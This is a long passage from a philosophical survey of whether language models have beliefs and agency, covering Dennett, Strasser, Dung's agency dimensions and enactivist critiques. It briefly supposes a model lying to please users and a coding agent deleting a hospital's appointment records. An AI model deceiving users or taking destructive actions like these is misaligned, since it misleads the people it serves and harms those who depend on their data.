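For interpretationists, method matters even less. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to make sense of what it does. The best-known version comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system, such as a chess computer, will do. From the physical stance, we would work out the computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits. From the design stance, we would use its program. From the intentional stance, the only practical one for a human opponent, we assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what move a rational player would make.

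Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it has them, and that there is nothing more to having them. If Martians were clever enough to reach Earth, he wrote, they would have beliefs and desires "no matter what their internal structure". *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay on an online forum, applies this to language models. Taking the intentional stance towards a hammer wouldn't help to predict anything. With a language model, the other stances help little, because knowing that the model consists of layers and weights hardly tells a user how it will reply.

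Readers of the essay raised two objections in the comments. One was that "wants" implies different things in different cases. We can say that a thermostat wants to keep the room warm, but nobody then expects it to make long-term plans. So saying that a language model wants something predicts little until we know which of our usual expectations hold for it. The other was that models still have what Dennett called "shocking gaps" in understanding, such as confidently invented facts, and that the intentional stance stops predicting well at these points. This second objection is about behaviour, so it would weaken if models behaved more consistently. Interpretationists have no comparable way to account for a discovery that a well-behaved model works strangely inside, although Dennett, in his exchange with Block, was willing to set a condition on the processing.

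### Three departures from Dennett

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models meet the conditions of Dennett's theory and of its main rival, representationalism, which requires beliefs to be internal states that represent the world and play the right part in producing behaviour. They argue that models do have internal representations, but doubt whether models act stably enough for either theory. Small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

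Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to this problem. Perhaps each conversation creates a new agent, so that one session wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps the model has a single goal, such as pleasing the user, and its shifting answers are lies. Both replies have weaknesses. Splitting a model into many short-lived agents makes consistent goals too easy to find, because each agent has so little time to be inconsistent. And the claim that a model is lying already assumes that it has beliefs to hide. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but they expect representationalists to have an easier time settling it than interpretationists, because researchers can examine a network's internal states far more fully than a person's. This makes evidence about method more important for representationalists than for Dennett.

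Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use the intentional stance to solve a particular problem about meaning, whereas Dennett applied it to behaviour in general. They defend the idea that language models are cultural technologies, like photocopiers or printing presses, whose output has meaning because people wrote the original text. But models also seem to introduce new names. A model might draw a castle out of keyboard characters, call one tower "Oldkeep", and go on using the name, though no human text connects that name with that tower. According to Millière and Buckner, Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model has attitudes such as intentions if ascribing them gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour, and that it could then have the intention that naming requires.

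Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than any of these in *Going Whole Hog*, a 2025 book manuscript. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans, which knows, believes and desires things. Millière and Buckner reconstruct Cappelen and Dever's argument in two steps. First, we have a reliable everyday practice of recognising acts such as answering a question, and when we apply it to ChatGPT we find that it answers questions. Second, answering a question requires some beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that ChatGPT answers questions also justifies us in saying that it has beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever thus start from single acts that they think we can simply observe, whereas Dennett's case rests on the success of a whole strategy of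 prediction.

The second step can also be used in reverse. If answering requires beliefs, then someone who doubts that ChatGPT has beliefs has a reason to doubt that it answers questions in the full sense. We say that a ticket machine asks where we are going, but when a philosopher tells us that asking requires curiosity, we conclude that we were speaking loosely, not that the machine is curious. Cappelen and Dever need something other than our ordinary way of speaking to show that we don't also speak loosely about ChatGPT.

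### What ordinary practice can prove

Grzankowski and colleagues, who defend a more modest position, first reply to people who dismiss talk of a model's beliefs because the model "just does matrix multiplication". A neuroscientist can describe what happens in a woman's brain when she reaches for a glass, and this description doesn't normally make it false that she reached because she was thirsty. Anyone who thinks the low-level description rules out the psychological one for models must either accept the same conclusion for people or explain the difference. The low-level description also fits every output a model could produce, so it doesn't help predict which one the model will produce. If a model has theory of mind, however, we can expect it to do well on other tests of that ability.

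This reply works against descriptions that are true of every language model, but not against a specific discovery about method. If researchers found that a model answers questions about Maxi by choosing whichever container the story mentions first, that finding would compete directly with the claim that the model tracks his beliefs, and it would yield its own predictions. Grzankowski and colleagues allow for this, since they take their argument to leave open whether models use shallow pattern matching or a general ability.

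Grzankowski and colleagues then argue that the ordinary practice of ascribing mental states to models gives some support for doing so, though other evidence can defeat it. They compare "belief" with "plant". Botanists told people that kelp isn't a plant, but they still looked for a scientific category that covered most of what people called plants. Similarly, if people readily speak of what a chatbot believes, theorists have a reason to look for a kind of belief that chatbots could have. Grzankowski and colleagues propose Fodor's account, in which a belief is an internal state that can be true or false and that has the effects we expect of beliefs. Human belief may involve more than this, but they argue that a model with such states would have a lean kind of belief, which is still a mental state. They don't extend the argument to consciousness, which many theorists think requires a much more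 integrated system, along with emotional sensitivity and self-awareness.

Millière and Buckner cite a survey of US adults by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, in which 67 per cent granted ChatGPT at least some possibility of having experiences. That figure includes people who thought it very unlikely, but it still creates a problem for the argument from practice. If the way people talk supports the claim that chatbots have beliefs, it should also give at least a little support to the claim that they have experiences. Grzankowski and colleagues can reply that consciousness requires more than belief does. But then we need a theory of each mental state to decide whether to trust ordinary practice about it, and the practice itself contributes much less to the argument.

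The practice is weaker evidence because people also tend to talk this way about systems without minds. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe attributing human traits to technology as an automatic response that even experts have. They used a small language model to find sentences in computer science abstracts where "he" or "she" would fit a system better than "it". Among papers on large language models, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40 per cent in January 2023 to 48 per cent in December 2024. This measure of wording doesn't show whether the writers meant it literally, but it suggests that how scientists talk isn't an independent check on how everyone else does.

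Ordinary practice can therefore tell us something about what the word "belief" means, but much less about whether a given model has beliefs. Fodor's lean beliefs, for example, are internal states with particular effects, so only examining the network could show that a model has them. Even on the question of meaning, what people would say about a chatbot once they understood how it worked matters more than what they say after chatting with it. People stopped admiring Jones's chess once they knew his method.

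### How general is general enough?

Millière and Rathkopf's standard of a robust and general method also needs to be more precise. It can't require success everywhere, because people would fail it. In some well-known experiments, people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which is impossible. As Grzankowski and colleagues note, psychologists conclude only that people use a different rule of thumb in some situations, not that they can't reason about such probabilities.

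Generality also has to mean more than getting every case right. A twelve-hour clock has only 144 sums, so a table could hold them all. The table for ordinary addition failed because there was always another sum outside it, but this one is complete. To find fault with it, we have to look at how it works. Deleting one entry would spoil one answer, while damaging a procedure based on rotation would spoil many. Nicholas Shea's distinction between two kinds of computation, which Millière and Buckner discuss, helps explain why. Some computations depend on particular contents, as when a model has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Others apply the same procedure whatever the contents, as when someone infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*".

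Real networks can fall between these. Researchers trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The game has four possible opening moves, and in one experiment they left out every training game that began with one particular opening. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the network played equally well in the part of the game it had never seen. But they also report that other researchers think it chooses moves by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few principles. If that is correct, the network generalises well to new cases without having a single general method, and it is unclear whether it meets Millière and Rathkopf's standard. Competence may come in degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several of their own conditions for representation do, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

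Someone also has to choose the test cases, because researchers don't agree on what counts as a problem in theory of mind the way mathematicians agree on what counts as a sum. Most of the tests come from research on people. One assumption that Ibrahim and Cheng say researchers should question is that we should measure models in human-like ways, and they recommend tests that allow for difficulties specific to models. If we only use problems that people find manageable, we make human thought the standard again without having argued for it. Most of us would lose track of who knows what in an email thread between a hundred people, and we would blame our memories without doubting that we understand other minds. A model that loses track of a story for a comparable reason deserves the same allowance.

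Test conditions can affect how language models compare with people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

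A sceptic can keep inventing harder problems until a model fails, and an enthusiast can keep blaming the failures on auxiliary factors. They could limit this by agreeing in advance on what the ability is and which cases call for it. For false-belief tasks, they might use the criterion from the Clever Hans case and require that answers depend on what makes them right, across many kinds of story. But they would first have to agree on how coarsely to describe the ability. Someone who thinks understanding Maxi means imagining oneself in his place won't accept a list of cases that a model could get right in some other way.

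## The case for a lesser or different kind of agency

A two-year-old helping her father lay the table carries spoons, puts most of them where they belong and fetches another when he points to a gap. She can't explain why she is doing it, and she is probably too young to pass the false-belief test of saying where Maxi will look for his chocolate. Most people would still say that she is helping, and nobody would call her a tool. In *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, Strasser (2024) criticizes philosophers of action for describing ideal cases that are rare in everyday life, which leaves out the abilities of children, animals and artificial systems. Strasser and several other philosophers propose weaker conditions, under which some machines might be agents of a lesser or different kind.

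In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby mainly argue against Davidson's account of action, because he held that nobody can have just one belief. They give the example of someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee. If she didn't believe that coffee is a liquid, or didn't know what pouring is, it would be unclear what she intended. On Davidson's view, an agent must have a network of beliefs that fit together, and he called the difference between having such beliefs and having none "dramatic".

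Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals seem to act, even jointly with others, without such a network of beliefs. Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello played cooperative games with children of 18 and 24 months. When the adult partner stopped playing, the children tried to get him to carry on. Strasser and Wilby also argue that Davidson's view would require children to jump from having no beliefs to having a whole network of them, but development looks gradual. This argument is weaker than the evidence from infants, because a child might pick up the necessary skills one by one but have beliefs only once enough of those skills are in place.

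Even if infants show that Davidson's conditions are too strong, it doesn't follow that any machine meets weaker ones. Strasser and Wilby point out that people doubt whether infants recognise minds in others, but doubt whether machines have minds themselves. Searle, for example, thinks that mental states depend on biology, as digestion does. Strasser and Wilby answer that the way living things are agents may be only one of several. They assume this more than they argue for it, though Strasser adds that people on Searle's side have not explained what machines lack, or how we could tell whether something has it.

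### Joint action with an unequal partner

In a joint action, two or more agents do something together, such as carrying a sofa upstairs. According to an influential account by the philosopher Michael Bratman, two people carry the sofa jointly if each intends that they carry it together, each adjusts to what the other does, and all this is common knowledge between them. A toddler or a robot would struggle to meet these conditions.

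Strasser's *From tools to social agents* (2020) starts from the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same socio-cognitive ability. If so, the partners in a joint action need not have the same abilities or contribute equally. For example, an adult who lays the table with a child does most of the planning and makes allowances when the child forgets the forks. Strasser calls such cases asymmetric joint actions. Since the more capable partner can make up for what the other lacks, we can ask what is the least the other must contribute for the two to be acting together.

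Her answer has two parts, minimal agency and minimal coordination. Minimal agency requires internal states that represent something, but the system need not be alive, conscious or able to feel. Minimal coordination requires that the partner can anticipate what the other will do next, and that the two share a model of their surroundings or exchange social information, as when one points and the other looks. It also requires at least a minimal sense of commitment.

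Strasser takes her account of anticipation from Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly. They proposed in 2013 that infants and some animals can keep track of what others believe without having the concept of belief, an ability that Strasser calls minimal mindreading. In the Maxi story, a minimal mindreader would register that Maxi last came across the chocolate in the blue cupboard, and would expect him to act as though it were still there. This is enough to predict where he will look, but the method fails when someone is wrong about what a thing is rather than where it is. Suppose Maxi doesn't know that the school cook and the masked thief are the same woman. A record of where he last saw her won't explain why he would greet her in one costume and run from her in the other. Butterfill and Apperly suggested testing for minimal mindreading by looking for this pattern of success and failure.

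The idea of a sense of commitment comes from a 2016 paper by John Michael, Natalie Sebanz and Günther Knoblich. Two colleagues who have eaten lunch together every Tuesday for a year may each expect the other to turn up and feel some pressure to turn up themselves, although neither has promised anything. Michael and his co-authors separate the expectation from the motivation, since either can occur alone. Strasser counts either one as sufficient and says that only one partner needs to have it, which in the most minimal case is the human.

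But a commuter also expects her usual bus to come, so a commitment only the human holds can't distinguish a partner from a bus. The other conditions must then make that distinction. Anticipation is the most demanding of them, because a partner must respond to what the other person has and hasn't seen.

Butterfill and Pacherie (2020) show how modest abilities might add up. They imagine several kinds of simple creature, including one that can communicate and another that can deceive for tactical advantage. Their mixed descendants, the Kimi, gradually combine the two abilities and learn to deceive selectively. The creatures lack some of the capacities that classical accounts of joint action require, but they have "proxies" for others, which let them coordinate in a limited but useful way. Applying this to a language model would require identifying which of its capacities serve as proxies and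 showing that it uses them when it works with someone.

### Between a tool and a colleague

Strasser and Wilby also ask how people should explain and predict what an artificial partner does. They think Dennett's intentional stance leads people to expect too much. Many people assume that whatever acts intentionally can be morally responsible, yet it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down mid-task. Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that Dennett didn't assume this and had a separate "personal stance" for moral beings, so their objection is to how others understand the intentional stance. Someone who takes the design stance, and predicts only that the system will do what its makers designed it to do, will expect too little. The system chooses sensible means to an end within its own domain, though treating it as rational stops being useful outside it.

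They propose an "AI-stance" between the two, based on the difference between instrumental and reflective rationality. A system is instrumentally rational if it finds good means to a given end, and reflectively rational if it can choose, evaluate and reconsider its ends. From the AI-stance, we treat the machine as fully rational about means but don't expect it to reflect on its ends. For example, a route planner may find a faster way to the airport than any driver could, but it doesn't assess whether the trip is worth making.

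Working with a machine differs from most human collaboration when a designer or user sets the machine's goal. Bratman held that both partners must intend the end, so someone who helps to make hollandaise sauce at gunpoint isn't collaborating. Strasser and Wilby accept that the machine doesn't choose the end either, and conclude that the joint action is asymmetric. They suggest that responsibility can be asymmetric too. If a machine selects the means faster than a person can intervene, the person may deserve a smaller share of the responsibility for the result. They don't settle what it would mean for the machine to bear the rest.

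Chat assistants fit the AI-stance less well than route planners do. They have no narrow domain, and they make mistakes about how to achieve a goal that a fully rational partner would not make. They may also question the goal itself. Someone who asks for help with an angry resignation letter may get the letter along with a suggestion to sleep on it. The assistant may only be doing what its developers trained it to do, but a user who expects it never to question her goals will predict its replies badly.

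Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, discuss conversations with language models that seem to be neither tool use nor proper social interaction. In these quasi-social interactions, people draw on their social skills, and the machine has features that make their reactions "more than just metaphorically apt", as Strasser puts it in her talk. A user who corrects a misunderstanding and gets a better answer has successfully treated the model as a conversational partner. Strasser and Schwitzgebel suggest that future models might become "junior participants" in joint actions.

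Strasser doesn't want to add a third category between tools and social partners, because that would create two borders with unclear cases instead of one. She prefers a gradual scale that runs from tool use through interactions with social machines, animals and infants to interactions between adults. But it is hard to put everything on one scale. For example, it isn't clear whether a chatbot should rank above a dog, because a chatbot can discuss a novel but waits for a prompt, whereas a dog can decide to start a game.

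### Kinds and dimensions of agency

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that we should distinguish degrees and kinds of agency. They reject what they call threshold accounts, on which a system must meet a fixed set of conditions to be an agent at all, such as Kenneth Himma's view that agency presupposes consciousness. A self-driving car may deal well with a motorway and badly with a city centre. It may also steer skilfully but have little or no social agency. The social norms it faces vary by city, so pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to mount the pavement to let an ambulance pass, while those in San Francisco might be alarmed. A chatbot can't steer anything, but Symons and Abumusab count some chatbots as social agents because they respond to social norms and can change how people relate to one another.

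They argue that these distinctions help us assign blame. If a car crashes on autopilot, we need to know which decisions the software made and which the driver made. But investigators can trace a decision to the software without calling the car an agent, just as they can find out what its anti-lock brakes did. The example shows that we need a detailed account of what the system controlled, though it is less clear that we need the word "agency" to give one.

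Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, offers a more exact scheme, with five dimensions. A system's scores on them make up its agency profile.

The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks or maintains some state across many kinds of situation, so that ascribing a goal to it helps predict what it does. A chess program meets this condition, unlike a pocket calculator. At a higher level, the system represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and chooses accordingly. Psychologists test animals for this by making an outcome less attractive. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make the rat ill after it eats that food. If the rat presses the lever less in a later test where no food comes out, it was probably pressing to get the food and not just from habit.

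Dung defines autonomy as the ability to start behaving without someone's deliberate intervention. A system is more autonomous if it depends more on learning than on what its designers built in, and if it can develop goals they didn't give it. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world directly. Dung rates it low if a person supervises and corrects the system, or if the system acts only in a virtual environment, and high if the system acts on the physical world without help or monitoring.

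Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time. At minimum, it requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means doing something unrewarding now because it leads to something better later. The last dimension, intentionality, is acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are simpler ways to act for reasons.

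### A chat assistant and a coding agent

Dung discusses chatbots but not coding agents, which write and repair software. Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report, searches the files, edits the code, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. Dung's criteria give roughly the following profiles for this system, a chat assistant without tools, and a thermostat.

| Dimension | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Thermostat |
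|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | At least minimal | Minimal at most |
| Autonomy | None | Borderline | Minimal |
| Efficacy | None | Low | High |
| Planning | Very limited | Greater | None |
| Intentionality | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Dung thinks the best way to predict a base model is to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately. For an assistant, the goal of giving a helpful answer would be more useful. A coding agent's goal is easier to see, because the agent keeps working towards passing tests when a file is missing or a first repair fails. It is harder to test whether the agent has the higher level of goal-directedness than it is with a rat. An experimenter could tell the agent halfway through that the repair no longer matters and see whether it stops. But it might stop because it has learned to obey such instructions, without representing the value of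 the repair.

According to Dung, ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it. Someone has to start the coding agent too, but it may then take hundreds of steps without further prompting. A company could set it to look for new bug reports every night. Dung counts video-game programs as autonomous because they keep behaving without prompts, although somebody has to switch on the game. By that standard, the coding agent seems to qualify while it is running, but the network inside it doesn't, because the harness starts every call.

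Language models without tools lack efficacy on Dung's account, since a person has to act on the text they produce. The coding agent changes files directly, but it works in a digital environment and often under supervision, so its efficacy is low. Dung's scale may underrate the agent's efficacy, because digital actions can affect people outside that environment. For example, an agent that deletes a hospital's appointment records would disrupt patients' appointments.

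For planning, Dung treats reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as typical evidence of sensitivity to instrumental value. Developers train assistants this way, but if they reward only single replies, what the assistant learns may not extend beyond the reply. Dung also notes that a chatbot that can't carry knowledge between conversations has little ability to plan long-term. When a coding agent adds a line to a program just to locate a bug, that line has only instrumental value. If the agent keeps notes, it can also return to an unfinished task.

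The two systems may contain the same network, so there is little reason to think only one has beliefs. The coding agent can check its earlier notes and change its decision, which looks like reflection on its reasons. But what a model writes about its reasons is unreliable evidence of how it reached a decision, so this behaviour doesn't establish whether the agent is reflecting on them.

Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency overall than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The coding agent therefore probably has more agency than the assistant. The rule doesn't rank a cat against the coding agent if the cat has more autonomy but plans less far ahead. It also doesn't rank the assistant against the thermostat, because the thermostat heats the room without anyone's help.

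### Agency with and without a mind

Luciano Floridi argued in 2023 that artificial intelligence is agency without intelligence. In his view, such systems succeed at tasks for which a person would need intelligence, but have none themselves. Strasser looks for simpler versions of human socio-cognitive abilities in machines, while Floridi thinks machines can act successfully without any understanding. For him, a language model has a different kind of agency from ours rather than a simpler version of human agency.

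AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, also separates what a model does from what goes on inside it. He assumes that AI systems are agents and argues that chatbots are social agents because they can converse. A chatbot can converse if it gives coherent, relevant replies for a reasonable time, copes with unforeseen remarks, and succeeds often enough, for which he suggests a rate of about 70 per cent. Conversation also requires noticing what others imply. If John asks Jane whether she is coming to a party and she says she has to babysit, she means no. AbuMusab cites a study in which GPT-4 recognised such implications 84 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 92 per cent for people.

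Block's lookup machine would meet all three conditions. AbuMusab could accept that it is a social agent, since he says conversation doesn't require beliefs or intentions about one's own sentences. But his conditions don't help the many people who wonder whether a chatbot is a social partner because they want to know whether they are in contact with anyone, or anything.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) suggests that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, to which we can ascribe states like beliefs and desires in a limited and graded way. He sets aside whether they are conscious and what gives their internal states meaning.

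Shevlin's reasoning depends on a distinction between deep and shallow concepts. Some people report having no mental images, but can still judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. We say they do this without mental imagery, not that they have an unusual kind. "Mental imagery" is therefore a deep concept, like "nausea", and applies only if the right sort of mechanism is at work. Shevlin thinks belief and desire are shallower, so a system with unfamiliar mechanisms could have them. He concedes that such differences may partly be facts about words, just as engineers learn nothing from the fact that we say aeroplanes fly but don't say submarines swim.

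Shevlin also considers the idea that a chatbot merely plays a character. When an actor improvises an angry speech, the character isn't real, but the actor's intentions are, and they explain what the character says. If a chatbot plays a role, something must explain its performance too. One answer is that it stitches together fragments of human writing. Shevlin finds this plausible for base models, which often drift between voices, but less so for assistants, which keep up a fairly stable character and can search the web or use other programs. But this stability is still only evidence about behaviour. Developers could produce it by training a model to have goals or to write as one character would, and we can't tell which they have done from Shevlin's comparison with actors.

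### What the weaker conditions let in

Critics of weak conditions for agency often say that such conditions would make a thermostat an agent. Some computer scientists accept this, and Symons and Abumusab quote a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth that lists thermostats as agents along with worms, dogs and companies. On Dung's account, the thermostat is a borderline case. It keeps a room at 20 degrees when someone opens a window, which looks like maintaining a state against disturbance. But saying that it wants the room to be warm adds almost nothing to saying that it switches on the heating below 20 degrees. If attributing a goal to a system has to improve our predictions, the thermostat may not qualify.

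Strasser's conditions exclude the thermostat more clearly, because an ordinary thermostat doesn't anticipate anyone. Some thermostats learn when people usually come home and warm the house in advance, but they only follow a pattern in people's behaviour. They don't register what anyone has seen, so they lack minimal mindreading. If someone heads home early because she wrongly believes that a parcel has come, the thermostat can't use that fact.

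Counting a thermostat as an agent would not be a serious problem for Dung, since the thermostat's profile shows how little it has beyond bare agency. But it would make bare agency uninteresting. Anyone who learned that an assistant is an agent in the same sense as a thermostat would still want to know whether the assistant plans or acts for reasons.

Profiles don't avoid the question of whether a system is an agent either. Dung says that a system without minimal goal-directedness isn't one, so the answer depends on that single dimension, which he defines as Dennett would. His account therefore shares a problem with Dennett's, that small changes in a prompt can make a model appear to pursue a different goal. Dung also assumes that artificial agents are conceivable, because an account that excluded them couldn't describe how machines differ. Someone who thinks only living things can have goals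 has no reason to accept this assumption. They could still use his dimensions to compare machines, but they wouldn't call them dimensions of agency.

Calling a system a minimal agent is useful if it lets us predict what the system will do. The AI-stance, for example, would lead us to expect a coding agent that can't install its usual software to look for a substitute, and to accept a new task without defending the old one. If the agent is also a partner in Strasser's sense, it should respond to what its user has missed. If it moved a file while the user was away, it should expect her to look in the old folder and should tell her about the move without being asked.

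Another prediction is that a system with only minimal mindreading would cope when the user is wrong about where a file is, but not when she doesn't realise that two account names belong to the same colleague. There is no obvious reason to expect that pattern in a language model. Butterfill and Apperly were explaining how infants and animals might manage without language, whereas a language model has read many descriptions of mistaken identity. It may be able to explain the user's mistake when asked, but still fail to warn her about it while they work. No infant would show that combination, so a model that did would fit poorly at the bottom of a scale of human development.

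## The case that language models are not agents

Some philosophers deny that language models are agents without disputing their test results. They think agency depends on how a system exists and where its goals come from. On this view, a model could answer every question about Maxi correctly and write working software without acting in the sense that a person or even a bacterium does.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in detail in *Transforming Agency* that language models are not agents. They accept that people often can't tell a conversation with a language model from one with a person, and that models match or beat people on many exams. They also reject the label "stochastic parrots" because describing a system's smallest parts doesn't settle what the whole can do, a point Grzankowski and colleagues made about matrix multiplication.

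### The enactive account of agency

Their argument belongs to enactivism, a school of cognitive science that explains minds by how living bodies sustain themselves. The argument starts from the difference between actions and other events. A woman who reaches for her bicycle is acting, but she isn't acting if the wind blows her against it. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde compared definitions of agency from fields including philosophy and robotics. They found that the definitions shared the idea that an agent does something by itself according to goals or norms, and they drew three conditions for agency from this idea.

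The first condition for agency is individuality: an agent must produce or at least sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. The second is normativity: the agent's norms must come from this process of sustaining itself. The third is interactional asymmetry: the agent must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings and must adjust them according to its norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the molecules it consists of, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it has to keep doing this, sugar is good for it and a chemical that damages the membrane is bad for it, regardless of what anyone thinks. It also swims to where there is more sugar instead of waiting for some to drift past. The third condition explains why a hospital patient isn't acting when a nurse looks after him, since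 the nurse is the source of the care even though it serves his needs.

People also have norms that go beyond survival. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that habits can sustain themselves, somewhat like a metabolism. Someone who writes philosophy every day gets better at it, becomes more inclined to do it, and comes to see herself as a philosopher. She then wants her next article to be good, even though her life doesn't depend on it.

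### The three conditions applied to a language model

A language model fails the individuality condition, on their account, because people build, power and maintain it, and nothing it writes keeps it in existence. The individual is also hard to identify. It could be the text passing through the network, the weights that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. The model's activity during a conversation also leaves the weights unchanged.

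A language model fails the normativity condition because developers choose the measure of error that training reduces and the replies that it rewards. Nothing goes badly for the model when it gives a wrong answer. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find a mistake in its earlier output when asked, but doesn't notice it unprompted. This evidence is weaker now because, as they note, developers build self-checking into reasoning models, so these models can catch some mistakes without being asked. An enactivist can reply that this checking also comes from the developers, but then the argument rests entirely on where the norms come from, and the failure to notice mistakes is irrelevant to it.

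The model partly meets the third condition. It does nothing until a prompt arrives, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare what follows to something rolling downhill. But each new token becomes part of the next input, so the model's output affects what it does next. They also compare the model to Leonard, the hero of *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with photographs and written instructions. The model's only record of what it has done is likewise its earlier output, which it receives again as input. An agent system with plans, tools and stored notes comes closer to meeting the condition.

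Nobody doubts that Leonard is an agent, and his case shows that agency depends heavily on the first two conditions. He has a body to keep alive and wishes of his own before he writes any notes. If an agent system lacks both, better notes won't give it either one.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "interlocutor automata" and describe them as libraries that talk. An automaton carries out operations without supervision but doesn't set its own norms. For example, adding up an invoice is an action when a clerk does it, but an operation when a spreadsheet does. Language models carry out conversation as an operation too. Their output has the structure of purposeful activity because people with purposes wrote the training text. A model can write a recipe with its steps in a sensible order, from chopping the onions to serving the soup, without wanting soup.

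Barandiaran and Almendros think the user supplies part of what makes an exchange with a chatbot feel like a conversation. People often rehearse an argument with an absent friend and imagine the friend's replies. With a chatbot, the replies come from outside, but the user still imagines someone behind them. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore reverse Floridi's description of artificial intelligence as agency without intelligence, and describe a language model as a store of collective human intelligence without agency.

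Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that models can change the agency of the people who use them. The notebook in Clark and Chalmers's example only stores what its owner writes in it, and he decides what to do with it. A program that completes a writer's sentences as she types is more intrusive. It uses her earlier documents and style to suggest how a thought might end while she is still forming it, and she may accept the suggestion as exactly what she meant. They call this "midtended" agency, because her intention takes shape partly in her own mind and partly through the model's suggestions.

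Midtended agency doesn't make the model an agent, since only the person meets the three conditions. But Barandiaran and Almendros say that another person can play the model's part, as when a co-author finishes a writer's sentence. We would then say that two agents wrote the sentence, so we can't tell whether both partners are agents from how closely their contributions blend. The writer's feeling that the words are hers is also uncertain evidence about her intention, because she may have come to mean them only when she read them.

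### Language as something at stake

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, extend the enactive argument to conversation. They argue that claims that models have mastered language assume both that a language is a complete, stable thing that can be modeled and that a large enough collection of text contains everything essential about it. They reject both assumptions because they see language as something people do together. A collection of text leaves out gestures, tones of voice and what people choose not to say. They compare such a collection to water taken from a river, which is no longer a river however much of it there is.

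They argue that models lack three features of human language. The first is embodiment. Our bodies give us reasons to talk, and when words fail we can fall back on experiences we share. The second is participation, since a remark is incomplete until someone takes it up, questions it or repairs it. Mark Dingemanse and colleagues found that people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds in normal conversation. The third is precarity, meaning that speakers have something to lose, such as a friend or a job, if they misjudge a remark.

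Birhane and McGann find all three in "algospeak", the vocabulary people use to get past automatic filters on social media. Users write "unalive" for "dead", "accountants" for sex workers and "leg booty" for LGBT+. Algospeak works only if people badly want to discuss a subject and others share enough of their experience to guess what the new words mean. Birhane and McGann accept that a model could swap words if prompted, but doubt that a need to keep a conversation going would lead it to invent them.

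Some of Birhane and McGann's evidence concerns performance, and it is old. They cite a 2023 study in which over 90 per cent of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25, and they note how rarely models asked for clarification. Developers can train models to tell more varied jokes and to ask for clarification more often. Birhane and McGann also suggest that a model with a real urge to communicate would steer conversations towards what it wanted to discuss. But a model might learn to do this simply because its training rewarded holding users' attention, so the behaviour wouldn't establish an urge to communicate.

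Birhane and McGann's argument about stakes doesn't depend on any of this. A model could ask for clarification every 84 seconds and still lose nothing if the conversation broke down. But someone chatting anonymously with a stranger she will never meet again also has very little to lose, and she is clearly using language. Birhane and McGann can answer that she still cares about things, even if she hardly cares about this conversation. The disagreement is then about whether caring is part of using language or only the usual reason for using it.

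### Does agency require self-maintenance?

Enactivists have a good reason for connecting agency with self-maintenance. If a system has to do certain things to go on existing, there is a standard of success that doesn't depend on an observer. A slow clock, by contrast, fails by our standards, but running slow doesn't harm it. A theory without this connection needs some other way to say which of the many things a system regularly does are its goals.

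One objection is that people sometimes act against their own survival. A hunger striker is plainly an agent, and her goal is not to keep her metabolism running. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that she is maintaining a different identity, made up of her habits and commitments. But this reply treats an agent as a self-sustaining pattern of activity, and it is less obvious that only living things can contain such a pattern. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that digital systems might one day develop a form of agency, though they think present models lack the right organisation. They add that this lack may make the models safer, since a system that made its own norms could also rebel.

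Another difficulty is that the bacterium didn't choose its norms either. Evolution made it need sugar, much as developers made a model favour helpful answers. So an outside origin can't disqualify the model's norms. The difference that matters to enactivists is that the bacterium will fall apart if it doesn't get what it needs.

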